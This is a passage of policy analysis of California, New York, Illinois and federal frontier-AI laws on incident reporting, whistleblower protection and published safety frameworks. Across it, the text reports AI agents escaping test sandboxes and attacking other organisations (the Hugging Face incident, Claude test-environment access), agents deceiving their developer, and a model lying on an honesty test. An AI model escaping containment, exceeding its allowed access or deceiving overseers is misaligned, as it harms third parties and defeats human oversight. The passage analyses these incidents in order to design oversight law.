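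The reporting period might have started much earlier. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website that month. If OpenAI had enough evidence then to believe it had lost control of a model, the House bill would have required a report about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't judge whether it did, because METR and Redwood could examine only 26 June to 13 July and had agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI responded. To enforce a deadline that depends on what a company knew, someone needs the power to investigate what it knew.

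#### What OpenAI reported

KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. State officials outside California seem to have relied on news reports. Attorneys general are the officials most likely to sue, yet their multistate letter cites Reuters and Tom's Hardware. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

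Other companies then reviewed their own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems through a misconfigured test environment, and Meta disclosed a similar case. California's law covered none of them, according to Mission Local. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

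Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they are breaking the law. The emergency office cannot tell which explanation is right by waiting for reports.

### Letting one report count for several governments

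California, New York and Illinois can each accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own. Developers could then file a single report under a single rule, which is most of what preemption would give them, and the state reporting duty would remain.

The Illinois text describes the steps most fully. The emergency agency consults the Attorney General and then lists the qualifying federal rules on its website. A developer that wants to follow one of these rules declares this to the agency, and can later reverse that choice. The agency must update its guidance if the federal rule stops qualifying. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services decides which federal laws or guidance qualify, according to Davis Polk.

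The reporting duty in the July House bill would probably satisfy California, since the bill has a shorter deadline and a wider definition of an incident than California's law. Illinois would be harder to satisfy because it accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires comparable outside audits. The bill requires yearly audits only of large developers, which it defines as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill.

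The July text, however, would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the three state laws as its targets. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

Equivalence clauses suit incident reporting better than preemption does. If a later administration weakened the federal rule, a state could withdraw its approval and its own reporting duty would apply again, whereas a preempted state would have to wait for Congress to act. However, the Illinois conditions cover what the federal rule requires but not whether anyone carries it out. A federal rule could therefore qualify even if the office receiving the reports had no staff to read them, unless states added a condition such as proof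 that the office reviews each report within a set time.

### Data breaches and cyber incidents

Governments have two decades of experience with laws that require companies to disclose security failures. California passed the first data-breach law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. A company that loses customer records must work out where each customer lives, then apply that state's definition of personal information and meet its deadline. Some states allow 30 days, while others require notice without unreasonable delay. Congress debated a national law for years without passing one.

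Incident reporting for frontier AI is unlikely to become as complicated as data-breach law, the kind of state patchwork that AI companies fear. The notice required after a data breach depends on where the victims live, whereas a critical safety incident is a single event that a company can describe in the same report to every state.

Data-breach laws, unlike the frontier laws, also require companies to notify the people affected. Someone whose bank details have leaked can then freeze her credit. The economists Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. They could measure this by comparing states before and after adoption because states had acted at different times. Neither the Illinois act nor the July House bill requires a developer to warn the company its model attacked. In July, Hugging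 Face worked for days to fix the damage before it knew whose agents had caused it.

The comparable federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a substantial cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty to report falls on the organisation that was attacked, so even a fully working CIRCIA would not require a developer to report that its model had attacked someone else.

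Companies do not yet have to report incidents under CIRCIA, because Congress left CISA to decide by regulation which organisations and incidents the law covers, and that rule is not final. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology noted that, four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It cited this as a warning about federal AI proposals that leave an agency to define key terms later. If Congress had preempted state reporting laws when it passed CIRCIA, nobody would have had to report such attacks under either CIRCIA or those state laws for those four years.

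The act also shows that a single national government can create a patchwork of rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting duties in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. A bank could have to report one attack to several agencies, each with its own form and deadline. The department recommended a common definition and timeline and a model form, and suggested considering a single filing portal. Under CIRCIA, a company does not have to report separately if it files a substantially similar report with another federal agency in a similar time, but only where CISA and that agency have agreed to share reports. Moving AI incident reporting to the federal government would not by itself give developers one place to file, especially if a model's failure were also a cyberattack.

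### Which level should do what

The case for a national definition is strong. OpenAI's agents escaped from a California company's computers and attacked a company headquartered in New York, and residents of both states have the same interest in hearing about the next escape. Three states adopted the same definition, which kept compliance costs low but left the same gap in all three, so none could have served as a backup for the others in this case.

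The federal definition of a reportable incident should be a minimum that states can add to. If New York's financial regulator used its rulemaking power to require reports of any sandbox escape, developers would have one more type of event to report but would not have to change their models. Other states and Congress could then see how many reports the rule produced and whether any were useful. States that require more reports should still accept the federal form and timetable, so that engineers don't have to compare different reporting rules while they are trying to contain a model.

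Incident reports can reasonably go to several governments. The main risk is a leak, because a report that explains how a model escaped could help someone reproduce the escape. A single filing portal would reduce paperwork. The developer would submit one form, and the portal would send it to the federal office and each state entitled to it at the same time. States could receive a short notice by default and request technical details when needed.

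Whoever runs the portal could also cut off others' access to reports. The July House bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, but under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never writes them, the states could receive nothing. A statute should give states their copies directly. It should also include emergency offices, which the bill's opt-in does not mention, because in the first hours after an incident, deciding whether to protect hospitals and the power grid is more urgent for a state than deciding whether to sue.

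A national body has its clearest advantage in checking reports. The state's four-part report would not have covered the questions Arnold and Llerena list about the Hugging Face incident, such as how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Answering them takes people who understand these systems and have the legal power to demand records. Arnold and Llerena think that states will often lack the resources and expertise where national security is involved, and that a report has little value if it stays with a state agency that has limited authority.

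Pooling reports also reveals patterns. OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw and Anthropic's models through a misconfigured environment, but in both cases a test that the company believed was sealed off had a route to the internet. An analyst with both reports could have warned every other developer to check its own tests, while an emergency office that received only one would have had less reason to do so. Instead, the companies learned of the shared problem from each other's voluntary public statements.

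State officials should still read the reports themselves. California's office interpreted the law narrowly in August, and a federal office might do the same if it depends on a developer's goodwill or if the federal government uses the developer's models. State officials who disagree can go to court or ask the national body to investigate. They need the report to do either, but they don't need their own laboratory.

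## Protecting employees who report dangers

An AI developer's employees may know of dangers that the company never reports, and whistleblower laws make it safer for them to speak up. Most American employers can fire workers for almost any reason, a rule known as employment at will, so without such a law a company can usually fire an engineer for warning a regulator about a dangerous model.

Whistleblower laws differ in which workers they cover, what those workers may report and to whom, what retaliation they prohibit, and what a worker can recover after retaliation. A worker whose case falls outside any one of these provisions may have no protection.

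### California's two layers

California already had a general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with the power to fix it. It does not cover dangers that involve no breach of the law, and a company could legally do many alarming things with a frontier model.

SB 53 narrowed this gap by making some dangerous conduct illegal. A developer that ignores its own published framework or hides a critical safety incident now violates state law, and any employee can report it under the general law. "Covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law.

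It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. If a product engineer finds evidence that a model gives expert help with nerve agents, and the company has broken no law, she may be unprotected when she reports it. A colleague on the biosecurity team would be protected for making the same report.

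Neither layer protects contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Late amendments removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press article, quotes a disappointed critic as saying that the provisions had been "winnowed down to only certain people".

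Under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, a covered employee may take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and the section does not mention journalists or the public. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees can still report a breach of the law to that office under the general whistleblower statute.

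Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Employees who file a concern get monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the concerns and responses at least quarterly, except for any the employee has accused. The Institute for Law & AI points out two weaknesses. If only a few people can use the channel, the company can probably work out who wrote a report, and nothing explicitly prohibits it from trying. Employees also need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation but only good faith to use the channel, so someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion may have no claim if the company identifies and punishes her.

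#### Proving retaliation

An employer that wants to punish a whistleblower rarely says so. It may cite poor performance or a reorganisation, and it holds most of the evidence. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

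Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General. An email from her manager complaining about the letter would probably satisfy the first step. The company would then need strong proof of an independent reason, such as a layoff list that included her name before she wrote.

A court can also grant an employee who reports a danger a temporary order, such as one reinstating her, if she shows reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. These remedies matter more than the state's fine, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

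Protecting employees who report dangers does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill did not make clear who enforces the whistleblower rules. The state justice department estimated that it would need eight staff to carry out its duties under the bill and could not pay for them without new funding.

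### New York and Illinois

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But the state's general whistleblower law is in some respects broader than California's special rule, which applies only to catastrophic risks. New York's law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a serious threat to one person can be enough.

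Illinois copied most of California's section, including the narrow class of covered employees and the anonymous channel, and added the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients. But it left out California's clauses on the burden of proof, temporary orders and lawyers' fees. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and does not include retaliation among the offences that carry civil penalties.

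Illinois workers get their main protection from an amendment at the end of the same act. It adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, and workers can sue under that act. The sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might cover one made to a newspaper, though no court will have considered the point before the law takes effect in January 2027. The general act also protects employees who tell a government agency about a substantial danger to public health, with no minimum number of victims.

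The Illinois text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 is about something else. Another exemption may cover the reports, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out. The legislature could correct the number in a one-line bill.

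### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is broader than any of the state provisions written for frontier AI. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and contractors, at any company that pays them and not only at frontier developers. They could report:

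- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, workers could report dangers to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, could take the case to a federal jury. A successful worker would get the job back, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration. The sponsors proposed the bill mainly because the industry's secrecy and severance agreements discourage staff from reporting to the federal government, according to Senator Chris Coons's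 office in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

Twenty-two groups have since urged the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to back the bill, according to Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The committee had not acted on the bill by early June 2026, more than a year after receiving it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

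That month, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which reused most of Grassley's text but changed what workers could report. It limited "AI violation" to breaches of federal law and replaced the separate grounds for dangers and security lapses with protection for disclosures described in a statute on federal civil servants. That statute mentions substantial dangers to public health or safety, so workers who report such dangers may still be protected, but a court would have to decide how rules for civil servants apply to an AI company.

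In July the same two sponsors introduced the frontier parts of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees had no way to report violations of the new federal duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, was more precise, noting that an employee could use the bill's confidential incident channel, which accepts reports from any member of the public, but that nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her for it.

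The omission would also have weakened California's law. The July bill would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not state whistleblower rules themselves. California employees could still have reported catastrophic dangers, but not breaches of the state's disclosure and reporting duties if those duties had disappeared.

| | Who is protected | Dangers that break no law | Outside recipients |
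|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law and SB 53 | Any employee for breaches of law; covered employees for dangers | Catastrophic risks only | Any government agency for breaches; Attorney General or a federal authority for dangers |
| New York, general law only | Employees and contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies |
| Illinois, general law and SB 315 | Any employee | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Government and law enforcement agencies |
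| Senate bill, 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| House draft, June 2026 | Same as the Senate bill | Possibly, through civil service law | Same as the Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nobody | Not applicable | Confidential channel, without job protection |

### What finance tried first

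Congress has already enacted two versions of this policy in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud. They file complaints with the Labor Department, can move to federal court after 180 days, and benefit from the same two-step burden of proof as in SB 53. Grassley's bill follows this model closely.

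Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department ruled for the employee in only 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage, and its judges did so in 6.5 percent of appeals. Weak claims explain some of this, but Moberly found that officials also read the definitions of who and what the act covered very strictly. This suggests that employees could also struggle under a law such as SB 53, whose central definition is vague. Congress and the Supreme Court later broadened Sarbanes-Oxley's coverage, including to employees of a listed company's private contractors.

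The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial awards for whistleblowers. If original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects. A tipster can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid about $255 million to 47 people, mostly for tips from earlier years. Two individuals sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips, so an agency offering awards needs staff who can sort through many unhelpful tips.

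Awards probably bring out information that protection alone would not. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, and the SEC revealed 7 percent. In health care, where insiders could already claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

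Finance law already protects some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. An employee who reported that a listed company such as Google had lied to shareholders about its safeguards could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, but the law would not protect an employee who reported a danger that the company had described honestly.

### What a state cannot provide

States ordinarily handle employment and contract law. A state can let workers sue over retaliation, refuse to enforce secrecy agreements, and require companies to post notices, but it has much less power over workers outside its borders.

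Suppose an engineer in Texas runs biosecurity tests from home for a San Francisco developer. She discovers that the company skipped a test its framework promises before every release, and the company fires her after she tells California's Attorney General. The Attorney General can use the tip, because the developer must obey SB 53 wherever its staff live.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law. An employee whose contract is under Texas law therefore probably has no claim under SB 53, even though the act requires developers to notify covered employees who work remotely of their rights. Texas law offers her little protection, because its whistleblower statute covers only public employees and its main exception to at-will employment covers only workers fired for refusing to commit a crime. She could lose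 her job for reporting a danger to California and probably have no legal remedy.

The Senate bill would let an employee in Texas complain to the Labor Department. However, breaking a promise made under state law does not violate federal law, so she would have to show that the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger. The June House draft would have made her case easier by turning framework duties into federal law.

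Federal law also limits how far a state can protect employees who disclose trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody can sue a worker under federal or state trade-secret law for confidentially telling a federal, state or local official about a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers reports to California's Attorney General, but only if they concern a suspected violation. SB 53 added protection for covered employees who report catastrophic dangers that are lawful, but those employees may still face federal trade-secret suits. California cannot grant immunity from such suits, but Congress could by extending the 2016 act to reports of these dangers.

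Classified information is a harder problem because some developers work for the military, and a state cannot authorise an employee to give its Attorney General details that the federal government has classified. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts and sets up no secure channel, so it would not solve the problem either. Congress would need to name officials with the right clearances to receive these reports, preferably outside any department that buys the models.

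States could pay awards from their own penalties, but those penalties are small. A 10 to 30 percent share of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not cover a few months' pay and shares for a senior researcher. The June House draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a large developer went without a required audit. The same share of a month's fines could be $3 million to $9 million, but Congress would have to add an award scheme, since none of these proposals contains one.

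### The resignations of 2026

Several AI company employees have resigned and raised alarms publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

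SB 53 would have done little to protect either man's public statements. It covers employees who report a specific danger to officials or certain colleagues, not those who give general warnings about extinction or a company's culture. Its definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff, whereas the Senate bill expressly includes them. This matters because companies ask departing staff to sign severance agreements. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened former staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. SB 53 bans contracts that block protected disclosures, as Tech Policy Press explains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but it does not ban agreements that forbid public criticism of a company.

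Employees may have used these protections without any public record, because tips can be confidential. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly summaries of reports from covered employees, starting in January 2027. Illinois has no such requirement.

An inside report could have helped after the Hugging Face break-in. California's emergency office decided that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, but an employee does not have to be right about whether an incident is reportable to be protected. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe in July that OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in a way the law made reportable could have told the Attorney General that a report was missing. Officials would then have had a second account of the incident before METR and Redwood published theirs in late August.

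### Who should protect the worker

The clearest reason for federal protection is that a warning in one state can benefit people in others. The sponsors of the June draft made a similar point about AI's risks, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that they "don't stop at state lines". Texas has little reason to write a special law for a few remote engineers whose warnings would mostly help people elsewhere. A federal minimum covering employees, contractors and former staff would fill that gap.

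State whistleblower protection should stay in place. Differing rules cost developers very little, since a company with staff in several states already follows each one's employment law. Judging whether a firm fired someone for reporting a danger takes no AI expertise, so state courts can do it as well as federal ones. States can also keep trying different versions, although with so few covered employees it may take years to learn which works better. The most useful experiment would be to pay awards to whistleblowers, even small ones.

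Assessing the tips takes technical expertise that eight people in Sacramento with many other duties may not have. For example, they may not know what it implies that a model "passed its biosecurity evaluation only because staff changed the prompts." The national body that checks incident reports should investigate these claims too.

The employee should still choose whether to report to the state or the federal government, because either may have reasons to be lenient with a developer. If the law protects her in both cases, the company cannot silence her by winning over one government.

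## Publishing catastrophic-risk plans and assessments

California's SB 53 requires developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, in three kinds of document. An employee who reports that her company broke a safety promise has a stronger case if the promise is in writing. The table summarises the statute, and AGORA's archive entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it in full.

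| | Who writes it | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; only large ones must cover risk | Anyone | By the day a new or substantially modified model comes out |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | State officials who need to know | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

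### What each document must contain

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its security for unreleased weights, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore release a model under revised rules before anyone outside the company has read them.

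OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers of danger for chemical and biological weapons. A tier 2 model gives someone with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. A tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI will not release a model until the risk that remains after safeguards is at a level it considers acceptable.

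California's legislators specified the topics that developers' plans must cover, but not what the plans must say about them. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risk. OpenAI addresses it by writing that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to doing so.

Each transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts in it, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document usually published with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, for example, reports that the company is treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, although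 it has no definitive evidence that the model has reached that level.

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, and companies can work with such versions for months before releasing anything.

The confidential summaries are meant to cover that gap. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, companies would have had to publish their assessments of models they used internally, which no major developer was then doing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In the final law, a summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records requests. The wording leaves several gaps:

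- The duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assessed little would have little to send.
- The act does not define internal use, and testing a model might not count.
- The office must review incident reports, but the act does not tell it to review these summaries.
- The clause that lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government does not mention the summaries.

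The last gap is probably the most costly. CAISI has the staff to judge what a summary implies, and California has the summaries.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. The act does not provide for routine inspection of the full versions.

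The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act sets civil penalties only for large developers, which weakens all these duties for smaller companies.

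### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois took most of this from California. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that New York's March amendments added registration. A large developer must file an ownership disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay fees towards the office's costs. The department could also prescribe through rulemaking what a framework looks like.

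Illinois requires developers to update their frameworks every year, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California requires a yearly review and an update only if appropriate. Illinois also requires an outside audit.

The cost formula used earlier, F + (n − 1)d, assumes that every extra version costs the same. These differences have unequal costs, so the total here is F plus the cost of each one. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose a developer releases five models a year and spends 250 working days on California's paperwork: 50 on the framework, 30 on each transparency report, and 50 on the four summaries together. F is then 250 working days, excluding the safety tests, which the company would run anyway.

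| Extra duty | Assumed working days a year | Share of F |
|---|---|---|
| New York: checking documents against its text and rules | 10 | 0.04 |
| New York: ownership statement | 5 | 0.02 |
| New York: fees | Money, almost no work | – |
| Illinois: checking documents against its text | 10 | 0.04 |
| Illinois: disclosure statement to the state | 5 | 0.02 |
| Illinois: preparing for and answering the auditor | 125 | 0.50 |

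Complying with all three states costs 1.12F without the audit and 1.62F with it. The guesses could be well off without changing the main result. If everything except the audit took three times as long, it would take 90 days, which is still less than the audit.

The total would grow faster if states prescribed their own formats. If each new template added five days to every transparency report, five releases a year would add 25 days, or 0.1F, per state. Complying in fifty states would then take 5.9F, the figure in the earlier table.

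### The first year under SB 53

Most of the large companies had published safety policies before the law took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish a policy under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

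The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five of these companies had written fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear account of who decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy as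 well. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI companies' promises, so her choice of examples is not neutral.

#### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project also made the first public allegation of a breach, in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy, that rating called for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way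 to measure this.

The dispute is hard to settle because the company wrote the sentence it is accused of violating. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but no court has decided whether to read a safety framework the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted before the law took effect that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

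In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached California's AI safety law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the main complaint. OpenAI's new framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September. It had assessed both under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

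OpenAI does not plainly promise to publish a tier for each model. It undertakes to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The stronger argument for disclosure is that the statute requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, with the results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under that framework, it should have published a summary. If it did not carry out that assessment, it may have broken the framework.

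Google faced a milder complaint. On 12 February it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety checks. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean the model card came out a week late.

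As of early December, none of this appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The allegations still resemble a disclosure case, because the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies.

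### Does one state's web page set the national rule?

People in any state can read a framework that a company publishes online, and the company gains nothing by writing a separate one for each state. That helps explain why lawmakers and law firms already treat the three state laws as a de facto national standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

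AI companies had been publishing safety policies since September 2023, and as Brookings points out, much of California's law codifies what they already claimed to do. The law added a legal duty to publish a framework and follow it.

OpenAI's framework is also partly a product of European rules, since the company designed it to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its four risk categories, harmful manipulation, matters under the European code but is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk. The published version only summarizes what the company prepares under that code. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria, while California has no such criteria and does not have the fuller text.

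Anyone can read the plans that SB 53 requires developers to publish online, but only California's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law. An Ohioan who notices that a developer has broken a published commitment can complain to California officials and must rely on them to act. Nobody in Ohio receives developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Weaknesses in a national rule also affect readers everywhere. If Gallagher's account of Anthropic's two documents is fair, a company can meet the law with a legally binding plan that commits it to less than the plan it had written voluntarily.

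### Letting companies choose their own bar

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and to be honest about it. A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because a company that promises little has few promises to break.

xAI's experience shows why a company's lawyers might want vagueness. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI undertook not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Because xAI had published a number, anyone could see the problem.

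Pressure can also distort the measurements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that strict commitments had created enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. If Anthropic had paused, competitors without such commitments would have kept going, which is a good argument for one minimum standard that binds every developer at once.

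The other objection is that no state agency can judge whether the documents are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events since then mostly support this. A nonprofit could see online that the risk tiers were missing, but it could not have known whether a published tier was accurate. The Attorney General's subpoenas did not fully solve the problem either. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

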